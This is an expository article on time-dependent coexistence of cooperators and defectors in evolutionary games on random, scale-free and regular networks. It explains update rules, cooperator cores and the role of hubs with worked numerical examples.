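# Time-dependent coexistence of cooperators and defectors in evolutionary games on heterogeneous networks

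## Games on networks and the meanings of coexistence

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread when the success of each depends on what others do. Individuals play a game, receive payoffs, and then copy or inherit the behaviours that had high payoffs. John Maynard Smith adapted the method from economics for biology, and sociologists, anthropologists and physicists have since adopted it. In an evolutionary game on a network, each player plays only with its neighbours, the players it is linked to.

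Much of this work concerns cooperation, meaning behaviour that lowers an individual's own payoff and benefits somebody else. The usual question is whether cooperators or defectors take over. In some models neither does. Both behaviours persist while individuals keep switching between them, or the whole population swings from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting and back. Time-dependent coexistence covers both outcomes. Its possible causes are the payoffs of the game, differences in how many neighbours players have, the rule by which players copy one another, noise in the copying, and a player's freedom to treat each neighbour differently.

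### The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation to defect, and the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, so a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

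Researchers studying the game on networks mostly use one of two simpler versions. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke (1998) followed an earlier model by Nowak and May in setting R = 1 and P = S = 0, so only T varies. In the other version, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b.

| A player's payoff | T version, partner cooperates | T version, partner defects | b and c version, partner cooperates | b and c version, partner defects |
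|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | 0 | b − c | −c |
| Player defects | T | 0 | b | 0 |

Several papers write the temptation T as b, which is easy to confuse with the benefit b. The T version and the benefit-and-cost version are closely related but different games. Dividing the benefit-and-cost payoffs by b − c makes mutual cooperation worth 1 and gives T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c), so T falls as b/c rises. For example, b = 5 and c = 1 give T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. In the benefit-and-cost version, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c against any partner. In the T version, it lowers the payoff by T − 1 against a cooperator and by nothing against a defector, which puts the game on the boundary of the prisoner's dilemma. Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, checked that their results for the T version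 still hold when S is slightly below zero.

Now suppose the population is well mixed, meaning that everyone meets everyone, and that a share x of the players cooperate. In the benefit-and-cost version, a cooperator earns bx − c per meeting on average and a defector earns bx, so defectors are always ahead by c. In the T version, the averages are x and Tx, so defectors are ahead as long as anyone cooperates. The standard model of how x changes is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. The rate of change is x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. With benefit and cost, this rate is −cx(1 − x), which is negative for every mixture, so cooperation dies out. For example, if b = 3, c = 1 and half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 0.5 and defectors 1.5. The population ends up with everyone earning 0, although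 everyone would earn 2 if all cooperated.

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in their review *Evolutionary game theory*, list the assumptions of the replicator equation: an infinitely large population, random meetings, no mutation, and change in proportion to payoff differences. Meetings on a network are not random, and chance affects the dynamics when the population is finite.

The snowdrift game keeps the temptation to defect but raises the sucker's payoff above zero. In the story, a snowdrift traps two people at opposite ends of a road. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone beats staying stuck, so the best move is the opposite of the partner's. With payoffs 1, S, T and 0, and a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns x + S(1 − x) on average and a defector earns Tx. The two are equal when x = S/(T − 1 + S). For T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, this share is one half, and both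 groups earn 0.75. At a share of 0.6, defectors earn 0.9 and cooperators earn 0.8, so the share falls. At 0.4, cooperators earn 0.7 and defectors earn 0.6, so it rises. As Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) explain in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, a well-mixed population reaches this mixture from any starting share other than 0 and 1.

In the snowdrift game, the payoffs alone sustain both strategies, without any network. Under the replicator equation, the share x of cooperators is the only variable, so it can approach an equilibrium but cannot oscillate around it. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) sorts two-strategy games into three classes by where x ends up, and only the class that contains snowdrift settles into a mixture. Lasting coexistence in the prisoner's dilemma, or oscillation in the overall share of cooperators in either game, must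 therefore come from something the equation leaves out.

Network structure can destroy a mixture of cooperators and defectors as well as create one. In *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011) proved that when players imitate one another on a complete network, where every player is linked to every other, the snowdrift game quickly reaches a long-lasting but not permanent mixture, while the prisoner's dilemma quickly ends in uniform behaviour. On a cycle, where each player has two neighbours, they proved that the snowdrift game also ends in total cooperation or total defection.

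### Networks, degrees and hubs

A network consists of players and the links between pairs of them. A player's degree is the number of its neighbours, and the mean degree is the average over all players. Every player has degree 2 on a cycle and degree 4 on a square lattice with links to the four nearest players.

In an Erdős–Rényi random network, each pair of players is equally likely to be linked. Degrees vary moderately. If the mean degree is 4, about four players in five have between two and six neighbours, and a player with twenty practically never occurs. The degree distribution of a scale-free network has a much longer tail. Such networks are usually built by Barabási and Albert's method, in which players join one at a time and prefer to link to those who already have many links. Some early arrivals therefore become hubs, with far more neighbours than most. In the resulting networks,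 the number of players with degree k falls roughly as 1/k³, so players with twice the degree are about eight times rarer. The biggest hub's degree grows with roughly the square root of the population.

In a network of seven players, Ana is linked to each of the other six, and the only other link is between Ben and Cleo. Ana has degree 6, Ben and Cleo have degree 2, and the remaining four players have degree 1. The mean degree is 2, but only Ben and Cleo have exactly two links. Many models add up a player's earnings over all its links, so a hub like Ana can earn several times as much as any of her neighbours. This is why hubs strongly affect whether cooperation survives.

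### Four update rules

After each round, some or all of the players reconsider their strategies according to an update rule. To compare the rules, we can look at what Ben does next in the seven-player network when T = 1.5, Ben and Cleo defect, and everyone else cooperates. Ana earns 1 from each of her four cooperating neighbours and nothing from Ben and Cleo, for a total of 4. Ben and Cleo each earn 1.5 from Ana and nothing from each other.

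Under the rule of copying the best neighbour, Ben adopts the strategy of his highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than he did. Ana earned 4, so Ben is certain to become a cooperator. Chance matters only when there is a tie, which is broken at random in the version that *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) describes.

The payoff-gap rule is more hesitant. Ben picks one neighbour at random. If that neighbour earned no more than he did, he stays as he is. If the neighbour earned more, he copies with a probability proportional to the difference:

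p = (neighbour's payoff − own payoff) / (k × T)

Here k is the larger of the two players' degrees, and dividing by k × T keeps p from exceeding 1. If Ben picks Cleo, nothing happens. If he picks Ana, p is 2.5/(6 × 1.5), or about 0.28. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues used this rule, and *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) notes that the rule leads back to the replicator equation in a large well-mixed population.

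The Fermi rule, named after a formula in statistical physics, also has Ben pick one neighbour at random. The probability of copying is now

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(neighbour's payoff − own payoff)/α])

where α is the noise. At α = 0.1 Ben is almost certain to copy Ana if he picks her. If he picks Cleo, whose earnings equal his own, p is exactly one half, though copying a fellow defector changes nothing. The formula also gives a positive probability when the neighbour did worse. A player copies someone who earned 1 less about once in 22,000 tries at α = 0.1, and about 27 times in 100 at α = 1. As α grows, copying approaches a coin toss. Szabó and Tőke included the noise precisely to permit "irrational choices". Other papers often use the inverse of α and call it the intensity of selection.

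Under introspection, as modelled by Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, a player compares its current payoff with what the other strategy would have earned against the same partners, then applies the Fermi formula to the difference. It does not copy anyone. Ben earned 1.5 by defecting. Cooperating would have earned him 1 from Ana and nothing from Cleo, so at α = 0.1 he switches with a probability of only 0.7%. Each copying rule gives Ben a fair chance of becoming a cooperator because Ana's payoff is high, but introspection compares only the payoffs available in Ben's own position, where defection earns more. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) recommends introspection for populations whose members differ, because a strategy that works for one player may not work for another who copies it.

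*Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games* (Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant for players who may cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others in the same round. Each player compares its average earnings on the links where it cooperated with its average on the links where it defected. The variant needs no imagined payoffs, since the player has tried both strategies.

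Only the Fermi rule, unlike copying the best or the payoff-gap rule, can make a player copy someone with a lower payoff. An introspective player does not copy anyone, but noise can make it switch to the strategy with the lower payoff.

A player who copies can take up only a strategy that a neighbour already plays. Once everyone cooperates, or everyone defects, the missing strategy cannot return without mutation. These two states are called absorbing because the population cannot leave them. With any noise in the Fermi rule, a finite population on a connected network always has some chance of reaching one of them through a run of copying. Coexistence in these models is therefore never strictly permanent, even if it outlasts any simulation.

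Noisy introspection has no absorbing state, because a player can switch to a strategy that nobody is using. Couto and colleagues solved the two-player case exactly. By their formula, in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, both players defect in 98.7% of rounds at α = 0.1. In a snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, one player cooperates while the other defects in 99.3% of rounds. The pair visits all four combinations repeatedly, so coexistence under this rule is strictly permanent, though in the prisoner's dilemma it consists of rare departures from mutual defection.

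### When benefit over cost exceeds the number of neighbours

The best-known result on cooperation in networks is from *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). Selection favours cooperation when b/c > k, where b is the benefit of cooperation, c is its cost, and k is the number of neighbours each player has. With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

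Selection favours cooperation, in the narrow sense used here, if two conditions hold. The strategy of a single cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors must have a greater than 1/N chance of eventually taking over the whole population, and that of a single defector among cooperators must have a less than 1/N chance. The threshold 1/N is the chance a single individual's strategy would have if payoffs had no effect. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator that fails 98 times out of 100 therefore meets the first condition.

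The result assumes death–birth updating. At each step a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with probabilities proportional to their fitness. This can also be read as learning, where a player must replace its strategy with a neighbour's and is more likely to copy a successful neighbour. Fitness is a constant baseline plus a small contribution from the game, an assumption known as weak selection.

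To see why the rule holds, suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. The cooperator loses c on each of its k links, and the defector loses nothing. Players copy their neighbours, so cooperators tend to sit next to cooperators. An approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours shows that, under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. The cooperator therefore gains b more than the defector and loses ck more, so it wins on average when b > ck.

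The derivation assumes that all players have the same degree k, the population is much larger than k, selection is weak, and each player treats all its neighbours alike. Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated 100 and 500 players on networks with unequal degrees, replacing k with the mean degree. The rule held fairly well, though slightly less so on scale-free networks, and b/c > k was necessary but not sufficient.

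The threshold b/c > k depends on the update rule. If a player may keep its own strategy as well as take a neighbour's, the threshold rises to k + 2. If instead a player reproduces in proportion to fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2020), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, proved that weak selection also never favours cooperation, whatever the value of b/c, when all players have the same degree and each compares itself with one random neighbour, as under the Fermi rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived b/c > k for a different rule from the four described earlier, so in models that use those four the formula can serve as a point of comparison but not as a prediction.

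McAvoy and colleagues examined a network with unequal degrees, in which six core players are linked to everyone and peripheral players are linked only to the core. As the periphery grows, the critical b/c approaches 23 when players update by comparison with one random neighbour. Under death–birth updating with a large periphery, no b/c is high enough to favour cooperation if a cooperator pays for each neighbour separately. This reverses the ranking of the two update rules on networks with equal degrees, and the mean degree does not predict the reversal. The exact threshold has to be calculated for each network, which used to be slow. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) presents a faster method and applies it to eight Facebook networks.

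Even where the rule b/c > k holds exactly, it only compares the chances that each strategy will eventually take over the network. It does not describe the population before then.

### Takeover, steady levels and system-wide shifts

A simulation that starts with a mixture of cooperators and defectors can go three ways. In a takeover, one strategy eliminates the other and the population reaches an absorbing state. In steady-level coexistence, both strategies survive and the share of cooperators stays about constant, while individuals keep switching strategies. In a system-wide shift, that share swings, with cooperation dominating for a while and then defection.

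The number of cooperators can stay constant while individual players keep changing strategy. In the following sequence of ten players, players 1 to 3 always cooperate (C), players 8 to 10 always defect (D), and players 4 to 7 keep switching. The pattern repeats after the fourth round.

| Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | C | C | C | C |
| 4 | C | D | D | C |
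| 5 | C | C | D | D |
| 6 | D | C | C | D |
| 7 | D | D | C | C |
| 8, 9, 10 | D | D | D | D |
| Total cooperating | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In every round, one player switches to cooperation and another to defection, so the number of cooperators stays at five. A graph of that number would look the same if five players always cooperated and the rest always defected. *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* separates these cases by splitting the average share of cooperators into two parts. The first is the share of players who always cooperate, here 0.3. The second is the share of players who switch, multiplied by the fraction of time they spend cooperating, here 0.4 × 0.5. The sum is 0.5.

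If players 4 to 7 instead switch together, cooperating in rounds 1 and 2 and defecting in rounds 3 and 4, the totals become 7, 7, 3 and 3. Each player cooperates as often as before and the average is still 5, but the majority changes from cooperators to defectors. The time average therefore does not distinguish a system-wide shift from a steady level, whereas the standard deviation of the total share rises from zero in the table to 0.2 here.

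Steady-level coexistence does not require hubs, or even unequal degrees. Szabó and Tőke simulated the T version on square lattices of 40,000 to a million players, using the Fermi rule and having each player play itself as well as its four neighbours. At α = 0.5, cooperators took over when T was below about 1.27 and defectors when it was above about 1.66. Between those values both survived, and cooperators became rarer as T rose. Selection in these simulations was strong, so the results are consistent with the proof that weak selection never favours cooperation under such a rule. On random and scale-free networks, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues looked at individual players as well as the overall density of cooperators, which they described as on average "stationary, but not frozen".

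The evidence for system-wide shifts comes from a different kind of model. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues let 1,000 players choose a separate strategy for each neighbour and recorded the standard deviation of the cooperation share over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps. The share fluctuates somewhat in any finite population. If 1,000 players each cooperated half the time, independently of one another, its standard deviation would be about 0.016. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues mark large fluctuations on their maps with a contour at 0.03, nearly twice as high. Fluctuations of that size require many players to change in the same direction at about the same time.

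## One strategy per player: permanent and switching players

In most network models of cooperation, a player uses the same strategy against all its neighbours. In 2005 Santos and Pacheco simulated the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game this way on scale-free networks grown by Barabási and Albert's method. According to *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, a reply to their work, cooperation became the dominant behaviour for all the payoffs they tried in both games. The average level of cooperation does not show whether the same players always cooperate or whether players switch between cooperating and defecting.

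### How copying strengthens a cooperating hub

Santos and Pacheco's result arises partly because a cooperator with many neighbours can earn more than a defector with few. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) compares a cooperator with N₁ neighbours and a defector with N₂ neighbours, each facing N_D defectors. In the T version of the game, the cooperator earns N₁ − N_D and the defector earns T(N₂ − N_D). If the two have equal degrees, the defector earns more whenever any of its neighbours cooperate. But if the cooperator has 20 neighbours, the defector has 4, and each faces 2 defectors, then at T = 1.5 the cooperator earns 18 and the defector earns 3.

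Defecting hubs benefit from this arithmetic too. If we swap the two players' strategies, the defecting hub earns 27 and the cooperator earns 2. The difference between cooperating and defecting hubs appears only after their neighbours start to copy them.

When players follow the payoff-gap rule at T = 1.5, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, 10 of whom cooperate, earns 10. A defecting neighbour with two links, whose other neighbour also defects, earns 1.5. This neighbour picks the hub for comparison half the time and then copies it with probability 8.5/30, so it has about a one in seven chance per round of becoming a cooperator. Each conversion adds 1 to the hub's payoff, which can rise to 20.

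If the hub defects, it earns 15. A cooperating neighbour with two links, who earns 1 from its other neighbour, copies the hub about once in four rounds. Each neighbour that switches to defection lowers the hub's payoff by 1.5. When only one neighbour still cooperates, the hub earns 1.5, and that neighbour earns more than the hub if it has two cooperating neighbours of its own. The hub can then copy that neighbour and become a cooperator. Gómez-Gardeñes, Poncela and colleagues (2008) write in *Natural selection of cooperation and degree hierarchy in heterogeneous populations* that imitation reinforces a cooperator's future success and undermines a defector's.

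Hubs can take a long time to change strategy, because the payoff-gap rule divides the difference in earnings by the larger degree. In the last example, the hub picks its one cooperating neighbour once in 20 rounds on average and then copies it with probability 0.5/30, so it would take 1,200 rounds on average to change if nothing else did. Simulations on scale-free networks therefore have to run for thousands of rounds to show which players have settled.

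The feedback also depends on how players copy each other's strategies. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* reports that results for the prisoner's dilemma on Barabási–Albert networks vary strongly with the dynamics of the game, which makes the scale-free structure less important than it first seemed. Hubs also lose some of their advantage if each link reduces their payoff, an effect left out of the argument so far.

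### Three groups of players

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues tracked which individual players were cooperating. They placed 4,000 players on either Erdős–Rényi random networks or Barabási–Albert scale-free networks, both with a mean degree of 4. Each player started as a cooperator or a defector with equal probability, and all players then updated simultaneously using the payoff-gap rule.

The simulation first ran for 5,000 rounds. The researchers then checked that the share of cooperators no longer had a trend over windows of 1,000 further rounds. After this check, they recorded what every player did for 10,000 rounds. They averaged the results over at least 1,000 runs, each with a new network and a new starting pattern.

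A player who cooperated in all 10,000 recorded rounds counted as a permanent cooperator, and one who defected in all of them as a permanent defector. All others were switching players. A permanent player might still have switched after the recording ended, but the groups did not depend on the length of the recording or the size of the network.

At T = 1, every player on either kind of network was a permanent cooperator. On random networks, permanent cooperators still accounted for all cooperation at T slightly above 1. Their number then fell abruptly, and at intermediate T almost all players switched between cooperating and defecting, so nearly all cooperation came from these switching players. As T rose further, permanent defectors appeared and quickly replaced them.

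The change was more gradual on scale-free networks. At every T above 1, some players switched strategies, but they never made up nearly the whole population. Scale-free networks had fewer permanent cooperators than random ones at low T and more at moderate and high T.

The 2008 paper by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues broke the scale-free results down by degree. The pattern falls into four ranges of T.

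| T | Permanent cooperators | Switching players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.7 | At least 90% of the population | A few, with low or intermediate degree |
| 1.7 to 2 | Share falls to about 10% | Take over among players with up to 11 neighbours |
| 2 to 2.9 | Only players above a certain degree, which rises with T | Nearly all players below that degree |
| Above 2.9 | Only the biggest hubs, and eventually nobody | Give way to permanent defectors at all degrees |

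A rough argument explains why the threshold rises in the third range. To remain a cooperator, a player needs a larger income than any defecting neighbour. If cooperators are equally common around everyone, a player's income is proportional to its degree, with an extra factor of T for defectors. A player can then remain a cooperator only if its degree exceeds T times that of its best-connected switching neighbour. If T rises by a small amount ΔT, cooperators with degrees just above the threshold k* can no longer remain cooperators, and k* rises by about k*ΔT. Because this increase is proportional to k* itself, k* should grow as exp(T). In the simulations, the logarithm of the threshold did rise linearly with T.

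Permanent defectors show no such tendency towards high degree. A defecting hub may receive a high payoff for a while, but its neighbours copy it and the payoff disappears.

### Why switching players separate the other two groups

Suppose a permanent cooperator and a permanent defector were neighbours. The defector would earn at least T, because it would have at least one cooperating neighbour. The cooperator's income is a whole number and the defector's is T times a whole number, so the two can be equal only if T is a ratio of whole numbers. At T = 1.5, for example, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and a defector with two both earn 3. If T is irrational, their incomes differ in every round.

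The lower earner then has some chance of picking the other player and copying it. This chance cannot shrink towards zero because there are only finitely many possible incomes. Sooner or later one of them switches, which contradicts the assumption that both are permanent. In a connected network, every path from a permanent cooperator to a permanent defector must therefore pass through a switching player, so a population with both permanent groups must also contain switching players.

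This argument requires that nobody ever copies a lower earner. The payoff-gap rule guarantees this, and the 2008 paper attributes the division into three groups to that guarantee. Under the Fermi rule, any player with a neighbour playing the other strategy may switch in any round. Even a player deep inside a group of cooperators can change once switching has spread inwards to its neighbours. With this noise, the labels "permanent" and "switching" can describe only what players do over a limited time.

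The same reasoning gives a test for whether a group of cooperators is stable. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues call a connected group of permanent cooperators a cooperator core. A core player with n cooperating neighbours earns n, and a defecting neighbour that has q cooperating neighbours earns Tq. The core player can copy the defector only if Tq > n, so the core is stable as long as none of its members has a defecting neighbour with more than n/T cooperating neighbours.

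For example, a core player with five cooperating neighbours earns 5. At T = 1.8, a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 3.6, which is too little for the core player to copy it. A defector with three earns 5.4, so the core player can copy it and break the core. If both players have six neighbours, the core player picks this defector in one round out of six and then copies it with probability 0.4/(6 × 1.8). The core player would therefore switch after about 160 rounds on average, and almost certainly within a recording of 10,000 rounds, if the defector kept its three cooperating neighbours.

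The next table gives the largest number of cooperators, including the core player, that a defecting neighbour can be linked to without threatening the core player.

| Cooperating neighbours of the core player | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 | T = 1.8 | T = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 7 |

A value of 0 means that every defecting neighbour is a threat. Hubs are much safer than other players because few of their neighbours have enough links to reach the limit.

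The players around a core keep switching, so the number of cooperators next to a defector changes from round to round. For the core to be safe forever, the condition must hold in the worst possible round, when an outside player defects and all its neighbours cooperate. An outside player with d neighbours then earns Td. If each core player has at least as many neighbours inside the core as the largest Td among its outside neighbours, no core player can ever change strategy. Core players with no outside neighbours are always safe. At T = 1.8, a hub with 40 neighbours in the core is safe from any outside player with up to 22 neighbours.

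If a core passes this stricter test, cooperation will never die out, however long the simulation runs. This rules out only one of the two absorbing states, because everyone might still end up cooperating. Permanent coexistence also requires some players who are certain to keep defecting, and the 2008 paper proved that both conditions can hold at once on a specially constructed network with two opposed hubs.

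### One core or several

The stability condition explains why a network's shape affects cooperation so strongly. A core player with only one cooperating neighbour earns 1, less than the T that any defecting neighbour earns. Each core player with a defecting neighbour therefore needs at least two cooperating neighbours. A group shaped like a chain or a tree fails at its ends, unless the players there have no links to outsiders, so a stable core normally has to contain cycles (closed loops of players).

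Short cycles are much more common in scale-free networks than in random networks. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues cite results showing that the number of cycles of length L grows as (log N)^L in a scale-free network of N players, but as (mean degree − 1)^L in a random network. For triangles in a network of 4,000 players with mean degree 4, these expressions are about 570 and 27, which are only rough estimates because they omit constant factors. The second expression does not depend on N, so random networks do not gain short cycles as they grow.

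In scale-free networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single core that included the hubs. The hubs connected cycles that would otherwise have been separate. As T rose, this core lost its outer members first and the hubs last. In random networks, the permanent cooperators formed a single core only at low T. At higher T, they formed several separate cores surrounded by switching players.

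A single core of cooperators exposes fewer of its members to defectors than several separate clusters do. The researchers measured the share of permanent cooperators who had at least one switching neighbour. In random networks, this share rose sharply at low T, where the number of permanent cooperators collapsed. In scale-free networks, it was much smaller, so many cooperators received a steady payoff from partners who never defected.

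At high T, the few permanent cooperators left in random networks formed simple cycles. Each member of a cycle has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. A defector connected to just one member earns T, so no simple cycle with defecting neighbours can survive once T exceeds 2. This explains why, in the simulations, the probability that a random network contained any core dropped suddenly to zero at T = 2. In scale-free networks, this probability was still 1 above T = 2 and declined smoothly at larger values.

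Permanent defectors were arranged differently. In random networks, they first appeared in several clusters, which merged into one before defection took over completely. In scale-free networks, they stayed in several clusters until they occupied the whole network. Grouping together does not help defectors because they earn nothing from one another.

### The starting share and networks in between

All the runs so far began with about half the players cooperating. *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* varied the initial share of cooperators on networks of 4,000 players and waited at least 10,000 rounds before recording another 10,000. Splitting average cooperation into the contributions of permanent cooperators and switching players shows which part depends on that initial share.

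In random networks, the starting share of cooperators did not affect the number of permanent cooperators at any T. The network's structure determined that number. Starting with more cooperators produced more switching players and fewer permanent defectors, which raised average cooperation at high T. Cooperation disappeared if the starting share was too low, and the minimum share needed depended on T.

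Scale-free networks had no such minimum. Some cooperation survived from any starting share above zero, at every T where the two strategies could coexist. The number of permanent cooperators depended moderately on the starting share when T was below 1.7 and hardly at all above that, but average cooperation depended on the starting share over the whole range of T. The permanent cooperators always formed a single core around the hubs.

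In scale-free networks, the number of separate clusters of permanent defectors was almost the same for every starting share, even though the number of permanent defectors varied. The researchers found no plausible explanation for this.

They also built a series of 2,000-player networks between the two types by attaching some new links at random and the rest preferentially to players with many links. As the share of random links grew, degrees became more equal and cooperation fell smoothly. Even with a small share of random links, a few runs produced more than one core instead of a single one, and with more random links, several cores became normal. Networks of up to 10,000 players behaved similarly, and larger scale-free networks supported slightly more cooperation because their biggest hubs had more links.

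### Hubs without links between them

The hubs of Barabási–Albert networks tend to link to one another, which could also explain the single core. To test this, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, rewired the links of Barabási–Albert networks at random while keeping every player's degree the same. The networks again had 4,000 players and a mean degree of 4, and the players again followed the payoff-gap rule.

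The rewired networks had just as many hubs but very few permanent cooperators, fewer even than random networks without hubs. Between T = 1.2 and T = 1.9, most players were switching, and they accounted for most of the cooperation. Some runs had more than one core. Total cooperation was lower than on the original scale-free networks, though it survived to higher T than on Erdős–Rényi networks. Hubs can therefore sustain cooperation without being linked to one another, but the large permanent core depends on those links. Santos and colleagues had already observed the loss of cooperation when they randomised the links in networks of 10,000 players.

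The rewired networks are an especially clear example of steady-level coexistence, because most individuals were changing strategy while the total stayed nearly constant. Poncela and colleagues counted a run as settled only when the cooperation share fluctuated by no more than 1/√N over 1,000 rounds, which is about 0.016 for 4,000 players. This is roughly half the level that Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues use to mark large fluctuations.

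Poncela and colleagues also tried to predict cooperation from degree alone. They assumed that all players with the same degree behave alike and that every player has the same fraction ℓ of cooperating neighbours. A cooperator with degree k then earns kℓ, and a defector with the same degree earns Tkℓ. A defector can copy a cooperator only if the cooperator's degree is more than T times its own, while a cooperator can copy any defector whose degree is more than 1/T times its own. Switching to defection is therefore possible between more pairs of players than switching to cooperation.

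The resulting equations predicted lasting cooperation if all players above a certain degree started as cooperators. When starting strategies were assigned at random, the equations did not reproduce the level of cooperation in the simulations. Averages by degree leave out which players are neighbours, and this determines whether a core can form.

### Networks with equal degrees

We can test whether switching needs unequal degrees by comparing these results with those from networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, Durán and Mulet simulated the T version on random networks of this kind, with players copying their best neighbour. They found three regimes when each player had more than four neighbours.

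If T is below k/(k − 1), where k is the degree, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns k, more than any defector with at least one defecting neighbour. Cooperators expand until the remaining defectors are too isolated from one another to be replaced, and the share of cooperators becomes constant. If T is above 3/2, a defector with n ≥ 2 cooperating neighbours earns more than a cooperator with n + 1. Cooperators can hardly expand, and their share settles at a low level. Between these limits, which strategy earns more depends on how many cooperating neighbours each player has. Players at the boundaries between cooperators and defectors keep switching, and the share of cooperators may fluctuate. For degree 5, this middle regime lies between T = 1.25 and T = 1.5. It was absent for degree 4, and Durán and Mulet could not explain its absence analytically.

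When all players had the same degree, switching occurred only within a limited range of T. When degrees varied around a mean, as in an Erdős–Rényi network, the fluctuating regime was the only one at every value of T. Some cooperators had so many links that they could resist at high T, and cooperators could not win every contest at any T above 1. In a comparison at mean degree 6, cooperation was also higher with varied degrees than with equal degrees at every T. The game and the copying rule were the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of varied degrees fairly well.

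Switching can be permanent under this rule. Apart from ties, copying the best neighbour involves no chance, and a finite network has finitely many arrangements of cooperators and defectors, so the population must eventually return to an earlier arrangement and then repeat the same sequence forever. If that sequence contains more than one arrangement, some players never stop switching. But a network of 10,000 players has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible arrangements, so the repetition may take far too long to observe.

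Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, examined which groups of cooperators survive when degrees are equal. The simulations used a square lattice of 100 by 100 players, each linked to the eight players around it, and a random network of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. Half the players cooperated at the start, and everyone copied the best neighbour. There were 1,000 runs of 100 steps for each value of T. The table gives the average number of cooperators at the end.

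| T | Lattice | Random network, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 9,370 | 9,170 |
| 1.20 | 8,970 | 4,990 |
| 1.45 | 8,800 | 1,900 |
| 1.60 | 4,300 | about 20 |
| 1.67 | 2.2 | about 40 |
| 1.80 | 0.5 | about 40 |
| 2.00 | 0.08 | 2.6 |

On the lattice, the only groups of cooperators that survived above T = 5/3 were full rectangles of at least three by three. In a three-by-three block surrounded by defectors, the centre player earns 8, the middle player on each side earns 5, and the corner players earn 3. The best-placed defector touches three cooperators and earns 3T. Everyone in the block is next to the centre, so nobody copies a defector while 3T is below 8. The block grows if 3T is below 5, because neighbouring defectors then copy the players on its sides. For T between 5/3 and 8/3, it neither grows nor shrinks.

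The random network has almost no compact blocks. Most of the surviving groups at high T were stars, in which a player and its eight neighbours all cooperate, or pairs of linked centres with fourteen other cooperators around them. The centre of a star earns 8. Each neighbour earns only 1, but it sees the centre's 8 and continues to cooperate. An outside defector linked to one of these neighbours earns T, which is more than the neighbour's 1, so the star does not spread.

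Blocks and stars could survive at every simulated value of T above 5/3, but they rarely formed. The lattice averaged 0.226 surviving groups per run at T = 1.67 and 0.008, or eight in 1,000 runs, at T = 2.00. Segovia-Martin therefore attributes the collapse at high T to smaller and irregular groups, which stop growing or disappear before becoming blocks or complete stars. Stray cooperators make this worse by raising nearby defectors' payoffs.

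Neither structure would be safe under the payoff-gap rule. A player on the edge of a star earns 1 and might pick a defecting neighbour that earns T instead of the centre. A corner player in the block earns 3, and a defector next to it can earn 3T. Both structures therefore fail the core condition at every T above 1. Under the rule of copying the best, a single high earner protects all its neighbours, whereas under the payoff-gap rule each core player must earn enough to match its own defecting neighbours. Which players are permanent therefore depends partly on the copying rule, even for the same game and network.

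Segovia-Martin's random network also had a middle range of T in which groups of cooperators kept changing. At T = 1.10, most runs ended with one large stable group. From T = 1.15 to T = 1.45, no group was stable at the last step, and at T = 1.45 there were about 180 changing groups per run. Stable stars began to appear at T = 1.50. For degree 8, Durán and Mulet's formula gives 8/7 (about 1.14) and 3/2 as the limits of this range, which agrees closely with these results.

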